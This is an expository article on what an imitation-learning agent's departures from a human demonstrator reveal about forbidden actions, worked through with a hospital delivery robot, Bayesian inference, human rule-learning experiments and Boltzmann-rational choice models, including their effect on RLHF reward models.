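# What departures from a human demonstrator reveal about unacceptable actions

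## What can it mean when an agent departs from a demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, learns a task from examples of somebody else performing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a rule of behaviour by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The demonstrator, who performs the task, is usually a person but sometimes an older control program. Engineers choose imitation learning when showing a task is easier or safer than programming it or letting a machine learn it by trial and error.

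A departure is a single action that a trained agent takes and the demonstrator did not. Some tasks require the agent to reproduce a precise movement, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, while in others a different path to a similar result may be entirely valid. If only one action is right in each situation, every departure from a competent demonstrator is a mistake. Most tasks allow more choice, so a departure can be an error, a harmless alternative or an improvement, and an observer who sees only that the agent did something new cannot tell which.

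### A robot with four routes

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It can take any of four routes, and a staff member has steered it there ten times, always by route A.

| Route | Task reward | Times taken | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | acceptable |
| B | 1 | 0 | acceptable |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | slightly worse |
| D, through intensive care | 1.5 | 0 | forbidden |

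Route D scores highest because it is the quickest, and the task reward measures only how well the delivery goes. The hospital keeps delivery robots out of intensive care, but nobody wrote that rule into the reward.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A situation, which textbooks call a state, is the condition of the world in which the agent must choose. Here, it is a loaded robot at the pharmacy door. An action is one of the agent's options. The reward is a number that scores an action in a situation, and the value is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, usually with later rewards counting for less. An action with a poor immediate reward can have a high value if it leads to high rewards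 later. The robot makes one choice per trip, so each route's value equals its reward.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy that takes A half the time and C half the time has a value of 0.95. A demonstration is a record of the situations the demonstrator met and the actions they took, here ten identical entries. Several policies can tie for the highest value. With D ruled out, for example, always taking A, always taking B and tossing a coin between them are equally good.

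The acceptable set contains all the actions that would be fine in a given situation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly for question answering. Let r(x, y) be 1 if y is a correct answer to question x, and 0 otherwise. The acceptable set for x is every y with r(x, y) = 1. A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions, some of which differ only in wording, and the demonstrator writes down one of them.

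When rewards come in degrees, someone has to decide how far below the best an acceptable action may fall. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, addressed this problem in medicine, where several doses of a drug may keep a patient alive about equally well. Their program offers clinicians a set of near-equivalent actions instead of a single best one. Whichever action the clinician picks from the set, the value must be at least (1 − ζ) times the best attainable, where the margin ζ is a fraction. The best value among the permitted routes is 1, so with ζ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.9, and C just passes. If D is included in the calculation, the best value is 1.5, the threshold rises to 1.35, and A, B and C all fail. An acceptable set computed from the task reward alone would therefore contain only D, the forbidden route.

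### Copying actions and inferring goals

Behavioural cloning trains a model, such as a neural network, on pairs of situations and actions until its outputs match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible. If all ten recorded trips take route A, the cloned policy takes A with probability 1. The data record only the chosen action, not how close the demonstrator came to choosing another. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the imitator receives only "turn right" although a fuller record would have given an 80 per cent probability of turning right and 20 per cent of turning left. Cloned policies also suffer from covariate shift, a well-known weakness that Gammelli and colleagues discuss. Small errors lead the agent into situations the demonstrator never met, where it has nothing to copy and makes more errors, so some departures from the demonstrator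 are simply malfunctions.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer tries to infer the reward that would explain the demonstrations, then computes a policy that does well by that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare this method with cloning, using the example of a drive across a city. A cloned policy may include a right turn at one particular junction, and it can fail at junctions the expert never visited. An inferred preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs still applies at those junctions. An agent with that preference may well take streets the expert never drove, so some departures are intended under this method.

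Behaviour is hard to interpret because an observed policy can be optimal under many different rewards. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this as a key issue in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three sources of the ambiguity, and the robot's ten trips exhibit all of them. If every route earns the same reward, A is optimal, but so is every other route. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which routes are optimal. The trips also fit both a reward that ranks B equal to A and one that ranks B far below it. Depending on which explanation the engineer adopts, they could conclude that D is harmless or that B is bad.

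Practical methods therefore add an assumption about how people choose. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the most common one in AI alignment is the Boltzmann-rational model. In this model, a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how strongly the person favours better actions.

### Why an action may be missing

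An untaken action is an available action that does not appear in the demonstrations. It can be missing for quite different reasons:

- It is forbidden, even though it would serve the task. Route D is like this.
- It is worse. Anyone who takes C gives up a tenth of the reward.
- It is equally good, and the person happened to settle on something else, as with B.
- The person did not think of it, or could not do it.
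- The sample is small. The person does take it now and then, but not on the days somebody was recording.

Of the reasons an action might be missing from the demonstrations, only a ban or a lower value counts against it. The other reasons concern the demonstrator or the record, and they would keep out a good action too.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper also simulates this mistake in a small grid world with patches of lava. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal square, and so demonstrated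 a long one that crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore inferred a badly mistaken reward, and by acting on it earned 0.666 less true reward than it would have earned by acting on the reward inferred from the right set of options.

The same is true of inability. Demonstrator and learner often have different bodies, as Gammelli and colleagues note, and the best policy for one may not be the best for the other. Perhaps route B has a steep ramp that tires a porter pushing a trolley but makes no difference to a robot with an electric motor. The porter would then be sensible to avoid B, but the robot would have nothing to learn from that choice.

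A short record can also miss an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If the member of staff independently has a one in ten chance of taking B on each trip, the chance that they never take B in ten trips is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

"Worse" also needs care, because the recorded reward may differ from what the person had in mind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that a model's features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. For example, route B might pass the rooms of sleeping patients. Its recorded reward would still equal A's, but the person would have a reason to avoid it.

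Route D is hard to interpret because a real discovery would produce the same evidence. Suppose D is not banned but is a new corridor the staff haven't heard about. The record would still show ten trips by A and the task reward for D would still be 1.5, but the robot would be right to take D. Constraint inference, which infers forbidden actions from demonstrations and a known task reward, has to account for this possibility.

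### How to measure a departure

The simplest measure is mismatch, meaning the agent did not do what the demonstrator did in that situation. Routes B, C and D all count equally as mismatches.

A finer measure is how improbable the agent's action is under a model of the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the surprise of an event with probability p as −ln p. An event with probability 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Raw frequencies would give B, C and D a probability of zero, for which surprise has no finite value. A common fix is to add one to every count. Route A then has probability 11/14 and each of the others 1/14, which gives a surprise of 0.24 for A and 2.64 for each of B, C and D. A richer model could distinguish between those three, but it would need assumptions or data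 beyond the ten trips.

Both of these measures score one action at a time. A divergence compares whole policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two policies P and Q in a single situation it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as Q becomes a poorer stand-in for P. Take a case with only two actions, A and B. The demonstrator, P, takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the agent, Q, takes each half the time. Then

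D(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The order of the two policies affects the result. Putting the agent's policy first gives 0.511, because the average is then over the agent's actions, and the agent often takes the action that the demonstrator rarely takes. If the demonstrator never takes B, D(P ‖ Q) is 0.693, while D(Q ‖ P) is infinite.

The formula includes neither reward nor rules, so replacing B with D would leave every number above unchanged. The divergence between a robot that always takes B and a demonstrator who always takes A is infinite, even though the two policies have the same value. Joshi and colleagues therefore require their learner to come within a small margin of the demonstrator's value rather than match the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

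Another way to find departures is to train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and to count whatever identifies the agent as a departure. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes how this can go wrong in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained to pass as human will then chase stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The difference between the two players is real, but it has little bearing on how well either of them plays.

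### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who judges departures can make two errors. One is to treat an acceptable action as unacceptable. When the judgement is a warning, this error is a false alarm. For example, the robot takes route B because a bed is blocking route A, and a monitor stops it. The other error is to treat an unacceptable action as acceptable, so that the robot drives through intensive care. The second error is worse here because it puts a machine among critically ill patients, while the first makes a delivery late. In another setting, the first could be worse.

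A monitor that uses the surprise scores above cannot avoid both false alarms and misses, because B and D have identical scores and no threshold separates them. If it flags any score over 2, it flags B, C and D, and the flag on B is a false alarm. If the threshold is 3, it flags nothing and misses D. Using the task reward does not solve the problem either. A rule that accepts every route with at least as much reward as A accepts B, but it also accepts D, which is forbidden. It rejects C, which is a mistake if the hospital would have tolerated a slightly slower delivery.

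## When is it evidence against an action that people never take it?

The absence of an action counts against it only if the action would probably have turned up had it been acceptable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let f be the prior, meaning the probability that the action is forbidden before anyone looks at the demonstrations. Assume the demonstrator never breaks a rule, so a forbidden action is certain to be missing. Let q be the probability that the action would be missing even if it were acceptable. The posterior, meaning the probability of a ban once the observer knows the action is missing, is

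f / ( f + (1 − f) × q ).

The absence is nearly proof of a ban when q is close to 0, but when q is 1 the formula returns f and the observer has learned nothing. Every innocent reason for an absence, such as the hospital worker never noticing route B, raises q.

To put a number on q, suppose there are k acceptable actions, counting the one in question, and the demonstrator picks one of them at random each time, with equal chances. The chance of passing over a given acceptable action is 1 − 1/k on one occasion and (1 − 1/k)^n on n occasions. With a prior of 0.2, the results are:

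| How the demonstrator chooses | q after 10 demonstrations | Posterior after 10 | Posterior after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among 4 acceptable actions | 0.06 | 0.82 | above 0.99 |
| At random among 20 acceptable actions | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Always the same one, from habit | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 20 acceptable actions, an observer needs about 56 demonstrations to become as suspicious of a missing action as they would after ten demonstrations with four acceptable actions. This is a problem in practice because the engineer usually doesn't know k, the number of acceptable actions. In the last row, the demonstrator habitually takes some other action and would have done so whatever else was allowed, so no number of further demonstrations would help show whether the missing action is acceptable.

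### Where the examples come from

The first two rows of the table treat each demonstration as a fresh draw from the acceptable set, which cognitive scientists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the process that produces the examples is unrelated to the limits of the set, and the examples happen to fall inside it. A porter who takes route A because the lift is next to the staff room produces examples of this kind.

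Strong sampling leads to the size principle, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths set out in 2001. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) explains that, other things being equal, the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples becomes exponentially more probable relative to larger ones with each further example. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a game. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls. But each number has a probability of 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided die, so the six-sided die is (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely to have produced the sequence.

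The same principle applies to an action that people never take. If route D is acceptable, there are k permitted routes and each recorded trip had a probability of 1/k. If D is forbidden, there are k − 1 permitted routes and each trip had a probability of 1/(k − 1). Each trip by another route therefore multiplies the odds that D is forbidden by k/(k − 1). For k = 4, ten trips multiply the odds by (4/3)^10, or about 17.8. This raises odds of 1 to 4 to about 4.4 to 1, which is the probability of 0.82 in the table.

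*Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, a paper on language learning, describes the size principle as a common assumption in Bayesian models of cognition. Applied to the hospital robot, it would lead the engineer to ban route B, which is acceptable. If B, C and D each have an independent 0.2 probability of being forbidden, the probability that all three are forbidden is only 0.008. But ten trips by A are certain if A is the only permitted route, and have a probability of about one in a thousand if one other route is permitted and one in a million if all three are. Under strong sampling, the posterior probability that A is the only permitted route is therefore about 0.99.

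If the staff member instead picked a permitted route at random on the first day and has kept to it since, the ten trips amount to a single draw. With four acceptable routes, q is 0.75 and the posterior is 0.25, no matter how many trips follow.

The pattern of trips can help separate these cases. If all four routes were acceptable and the staff member chose afresh every day, the probability of ten identical trips would be about four in a million. So either the staff member did not choose afresh or the other routes are closed, but we cannot tell which from identical trips. A record with trips by A, B and C but none by D would be much more useful, because it would rule out a single habit and make the absence of D stand out. Some learning theorists drop the sampling assumption and let the demonstrator choose among correct actions in whatever way helps the learner least.

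### How people fill in the gaps

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied whether people reason like this when they learn rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, they gave people examples of rule violations and asked them to judge new cases. The main result, according to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, was that when every example involved somebody causing a bad outcome, participants did not extend the rule to people who merely failed to prevent that outcome. They did so only if the examples included such failures. A rule against causing harm covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, so participants chose the narrower rule that fitted the examples.

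The size principle may not be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred a rule about acts from a single example. One example usually provides little evidence under the size principle. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned, from the many rules they know, that rules tend to concern what one does. In three further studies, they found that this expectation, which is a prior in the formula, shifts with the rules a person has met before.

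Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly, with 480 adults. Participants saw an island of about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. In each group, about 35 per cent wore a ribbon (or, in another round, a hat). The experimenters picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a member of the other group and a visitor would also break the rule by wearing a ribbon. If the rule covered everybody, it would be a strange coincidence for all four rule-breakers to come from a small minority. The table compares the share of trials on which participants confined the rule to the sampled group with the share the size principle predicts if a rule for that group and a rule for everybody started out equally likely.

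| Sampled group's share of the island | Narrow reading, by the size principle | Narrow reading, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 71% | 43% |

People moved in the predicted direction, but much less far than predicted. Partington and colleagues likewise found, in their own Bayesian analysis, that participants chose the inclusive reading more often than an unbiased model would. They also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds took the group's size into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone.

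The examples in these experiments were violations, so a narrow reading left more actions permissible. Demonstrations are examples of permissible behaviour, so reading them narrowly leaves fewer actions permissible. This matters for what people assume about cases that no rule mentions. Philosophers distinguish two closure principles for such cases: natural liberty, under which anything not forbidden is permissible, and residual prohibition, under which anything not expressly permitted is forbidden. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) found that people who learn from prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, while people who learn from permissions tend to infer residual prohibition.

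In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. The rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns for half of the participants, and forbade both visits for the other half. All participants then rated how permissible it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions, although neither rule book mentioned the green barn.

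The mice had a complete rule book and an older mouse to teach it, so participants could reasonably assume that a teacher who knew the rules would have listed the green barn if it was open to mice. Ten recorded deliveries don't provide that assurance, so people may not treat everything outside them as forbidden, even though a set of demonstrations looks like a list of permissions.

People also consider what the action is. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), found that participants who had learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that a new action was allowed, but less so when it could be harmful. It is sensible to treat routes B and D differently for the same reason, even though neither appears in the record. A delivery robot could do harm in intensive care, which raises the prior probability of a ban on D.

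Orders are harder to interpret than permissions. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. The adults' average rating of whether the green barn was permissible was 4.02, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, though they tended to deny that it was forbidden. Children aged four to six were stricter. Of the 33 who heard the same orders, 23 said it was not okay to enter the green barn. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a later study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that children who learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new actions until age five.

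There is a reason not to copy these human habits wholesale. *Learning social rules* argues that choosing the narrowest rule that fits makes sense when rules are arbitrary, but that someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to new cases and close its loopholes. May points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails, so a theory of moral learning must also explain how people acquire broad rules. If the hospital bans robots from intensive care to protect fragile patients, someone who knows that purpose can work out without a demonstration that the ban probably applies to the burns unit too.

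### Showing and doing

Whether the absence of an action is informative also depends on what the demonstrator was trying to do. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares a person who performs a task with one who is teaching it. In its example of cooking a chicken, an experienced cook working alone washes their hands without fuss, but a cook with a pupil makes sure the pupil sees it.

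Their model works in two steps. First, an observer watches a demonstration and uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward the person is probably pursuing, on the assumption that the person is simply doing the task. Then the teacher anticipates this reasoning and picks demonstrations that lead the observer to the right answer:

P(demonstration | reward) is proportional to P(reward | demonstration)^α.

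The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favors informative demonstrations. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random, and when α is very large, the teacher always picks the most informative demonstration. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable as random draws with replacement, but a teacher would choose the second because a pupil who saw the first might think the concept was "the number 2".

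In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half earned it if a partner who would see their moves could tell where the goal was. Two of the goals could be reached by a path that revealed the destination early or by one that left it in doubt for longer. Over three trials per goal, participants who were showing a partner the goal took the more revealing path 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who only had to reach it.

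The second experiment, with another 60 people, is closer to the problem of forbidden actions. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. People doing the task went straight to the goal. People showing it went out of their way to step on the safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and walked back and forth across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task, and won just as many points.

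So a teacher avoiding a colour is stronger evidence of danger than a doer avoiding it. Suppose that orange is as likely to be dangerous as safe, that a doer would cross a safe orange patch one time in five, and that a teacher would cross it nine times in ten. The probability that orange is dangerous then rises from 0.5 to 0.56 if a doer stays off it, and to 0.91 if a teacher does.

Ho and colleagues also fed the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm still recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. But the researchers had barred it from assigning positive rewards to anything except the goal. Without that restriction, an algorithm could infer from the walking back and forth that the person enjoyed the orange tiles.

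What the teacher is trying to teach also matters. If the hospital asks a staff member to show the robot every permitted route and all ten trips go by A, the absence of B is strong evidence against B. Its absence means very little if the hospital only asks them to show the robot how to get to the ward, because one route is enough for that. An engineer who stores demonstrations should therefore store the instructions that went with them.

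### A rule or a preference?

Even when an absence is informative, an engineer can explain it in two ways. Reward inference treats the missing action as unattractive, and norm inference treats it as a breach of a rule. The original demonstrations may fit both explanations. A penalty of 1 on route D would lower its reward from 1.5 to 0.5 and explain why the staff member chose A, but so would a rule against taking D. The two explanations lead to different behavior if an urgent delivery raises the task reward for D to 3. With the penalty, D is still worth 2 and the robot may well drive through intensive care, whereas the rule would keep it out. A penalty works as a ban only if it outweighs every reward the robot will ever encounter. Maximum likelihood constraint inference, a related method, looks for the bans that best explain the demonstrations.

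*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a program that infers norms as logical statements, which can include terms such as "always" and "until". To score a candidate norm, the program counts the moments it would have to delete from the demonstrations for the rest to obey the norm, giving later moments less weight. It then subtracts the same total for an agent that acts at random. A norm therefore scores well if the demonstrator keeps it and a random agent often breaks it. The program also favors short statements.

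The comparison with random behaviour serves much the same purpose as q in Bayes' rule. "Never fly to the ward" earns no credit, because a random robot on wheels would also keep that rule. But the method has the same weakness as strong sampling. A robot that chose at random among the four routes would break "never take D" on a quarter of its trips, and "never take B" just as often. It would break "always take A" on three quarters of them, so that norm scores highest.

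The case for norms is strongest when rules depend on the past. Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a care robot that should give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. They generated correct demonstrations and applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm whose rewards depended only on the present situation. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot acted wrongly on 30 to 70 per cent of time steps. It had only two actions to choose from, so guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

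An ordinary reward would work if the description of the situation included the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but reply that designers would have to know in advance which facts about the past matter, and that this is almost the same as knowing the norm. Their reply is strong for robots that must learn unfamiliar rules, but weaker for a narrow job such as hospital deliveries, where the designers can list most of what matters. The researchers' own method can express the consent rule, but they did not recover the rule with it and expected the search to take a long time.

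They also ran the opposite test, on demonstrators that followed no norms. These were simulated agents in a grid of 16 squares, each pursuing randomly assigned rewards. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that obeyed the inferred norms earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This is a success for imitation but a warning about judging departures, because every norm the program found was really a preference. A monitor that enforced those norms would stop the robot from doing things that nobody had forbidden.

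## What does the noisy-rational model infer from a missing action?

The size principle assumes a demonstrator who picks among the acceptable actions with equal chances. The Boltzmann-rational model, which many researchers call noisy-rational, instead makes better actions more probable. In full, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(a′)),

where r(a) is the action's value and the sum runs over every action a′ that the person could have chosen.

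Suppose the hospital worker has β = 2 and knows that D is closed to robots, so the sum includes only A, B and C. A and B each have a weight of exp(2 × 1) = 7.39, and C has a weight of exp(2 × 0.9) = 6.05. Dividing by the total of 20.83 gives probabilities of 0.355 each for A and B, and 0.290 for C.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula in the other direction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated. For each candidate set of rewards r, a program works out how probable the recorded choices would have been and multiplies the result by the prior:

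P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × P(choice 1 | r) × P(choice 2 | r) × …

A missing action affects this calculation only through the sum in the denominator. A high value for B would make the sum larger and a trip by A less probable, so every trip by A is evidence against a high value for B. This happens even if the worker never thought of B, unless the engineer removes B from the sum.

### Where the formula comes from

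The oldest justification is an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how a slightly stronger version leads to the exponential. Suppose the ratio for any two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and better actions are more probable. The ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. So the ratios multiply while the differences in value add, and only an exponential function turns sums into products. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, many other formulas would satisfy the axiom.

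A second way to derive the Boltzmann formula is to assume that a person misjudges each action's value by a random amount and picks whichever action looks best. The errors are independent and all follow the same distribution. Pitis cites a 1977 result by John Yellott that, with three or more options, Luce's axiom holds only if that distribution is the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve. Gumbel errors produce the Boltzmann formula.

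Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If an observer knows only that a person falls short of the best reward by an average of ε, many distributions over the person's choices are possible. The Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy of these, so it adds no further assumption, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the route example, β = 2 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.029, which is only slightly better than the 0.033 expected from choosing at random.

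These derivations support the model less than they may seem to. A worker who never takes B, but takes A on 71 per cent of trips and C on 29 per cent, also has an average shortfall of 0.029. The maximum-entropy principle gives B the same probability as A because the observer knows of no reason to treat them differently. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose. Whether hospital staff choose this way is an empirical question, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite decades of psychological research in which people systematically depart from the best choice, for example by weighing losses more heavily than gains.

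### How a habit turns into a dislike

If the worker had the probabilities above, the chance of ten trips in a row by A would be about 3 in 100,000. Raising β cannot lift that chance above 1 in 1,024, because A and B are equally good and A's probability can never exceed one half.

When the rewards are unknown, the program can also account for the record by lowering the values of B and C. The table shows the effect of setting both below A by the same amount, with β still at 2.

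| Gap between A and the other two routes | Probability of A on one trip | Probability of ten trips by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.965 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so maximising the fit pushes the estimated values of B and C down without limit. A prior keeps the estimates finite. If the engineer's prior for the gap is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap is 1.58 after ten trips and 2.53 after 100 trips by A. The true gaps are 0 for B and 0.1 for C, so more data have made the estimate worse.

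As with strong sampling, this happens because the model assumes each trip is a fresh draw, so only a difference in value can explain regularity. The model works best on people whose choices vary. If the worker sometimes took C, the ratio of trips by A to trips by C would show how much worse C is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own method, which doesn't cover an expert who always acts the same way because it needs randomness in the expert's actions to identify the reward.

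*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises a 2022 theorem by Skalse and Abate, which implies that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right set of best policies, given unlimited data, only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. The worker doesn't meet that condition, because B is as good as A and the worker never takes it. The program will wrongly conclude that A is the only best route. This error may be harmless for imitation, since a robot that always takes A will still deliver its medicines as well as it could by B, but a monitor that relies on the program's conclusion will treat B as a mistake.

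### Ten versions of the same route

Independence of irrelevant alternatives causes a problem unrelated to habit. Suppose an engineer splits route A into ten variants, such as keeping to the left or the right of the corridor, and each still has a reward of 1. The sum in the formula now contains eleven weights of 7.39 and one of 6.05. B's probability falls from 0.355 to 0.085, although nothing about B has changed. A monitor that flags any action with a probability below 10 per cent would not have flagged B before the split. Now it flags every trip the robot could make, because each variant of A also has a probability of 0.085 and C has 0.069.

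Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Painting half the buses another colour should not make drivers switch to the bus. Pitis suggests checking whether the ratio of two actions' probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed. A hospital could close route C for a month and see whether staff still take A and B in the same ratio, though it would learn little from a worker who only ever takes A.

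One remedy is the nested logit, a model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The person first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within the group. For a group k, the overall value is

V_k = (1/β_k) × ln Σ exp(β_k × r(a)),

where the sum covers the actions in the group, and the probability of choosing the group is proportional to exp(μ × V_k). The parameter β_k governs choices within the group, and μ governs choices between groups. If both are 2, the result is the ordinary Boltzmann model and B stays at 0.085. If β_k is 20 for the variants of A, B's probability recovers to 0.325, and it approaches the original 0.355 as β_k rises further. The monitor must then score whole groups, because any single variant of A remains improbable.

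Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a remedy that needs no fixed groups. Their model reduces each option's weight according to how many similar options there are. If the ten variants of A count as identical, each keeps a tenth of its weight and B's probability returns to exactly 0.355.

Someone still has to decide what counts as similar. A variant of A that cuts through one corner of intensive care might differ from the others by only a few metres. A distance-based measure would group it with them, and a monitor that scored the group would let it pass.

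The same fault appears in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the best of several responses, and engineers fit a reward model to those choices, usually with the Boltzmann formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response, 40 per cent prefer another, and everybody sees two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes, so the three responses receive 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The fitted reward is then higher for the less popular kind, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, the votes are 60 to 40 and the more popular kind gets the higher reward.

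They also tested this on a real reward model, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, and favoured its own answers about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. One trained on sets of four, with three answers from GPT-4, was right less than half the time, worse than guessing. This happens because the 70 per cent is split three ways, which leaves about 23 per cent for each GPT-4 answer, against 30 per cent for the single answer from GPT-3.5. The reversal follows from the formula, so it does not depend on the judges being simulated.

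Standard training on pairs avoids this reversal, but a problem remains for methods that use the language model's own probability for a response as its reward. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60 per cent of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to an idea with 100. The trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13 per cent of the time. A low probability for a sentence may therefore mean only that there are many ways to say the same thing.

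### Choices reveal only β times the reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves each product β × r(a) unchanged, so every probability in the model stays the same. The product can therefore be inferred from choices, but β and the rewards cannot be inferred separately. Pitis concludes that it is meaningless to call a value of β right without fixing the scale of the rewards.

The assumed value of β can change which actions fall below a threshold on reward. Suppose another worker, choosing only between A and B, takes A on 73 per cent of trips and B on 27 per cent. The product of β and the gap in reward is then 1. An engineer who assumes β = 2 will estimate the gap at 0.5, while one who assumes β = 10 will estimate it at 0.1. If each engineer's monitor flags any action whose reward is more than 0.3 below the best, only the first flags B, although both learned from the same data. A threshold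 on probability avoids this particular problem, because both engineers give B a probability of 27 per cent.

A threshold on probability is also unreliable when the rewards are known in advance, because it is valid only for the β and reward scale for which the engineer chose it. With the rewards of the route example, C's probability is 0.290 at β = 2, 0.155 at β = 10 and 0.063 at β = 20. A rule that flags actions below 10 per cent therefore starts to flag C when β passes about 15. If the hospital instead scores routes out of 100 and β stays at 2, C's probability drops to about one in a billion.

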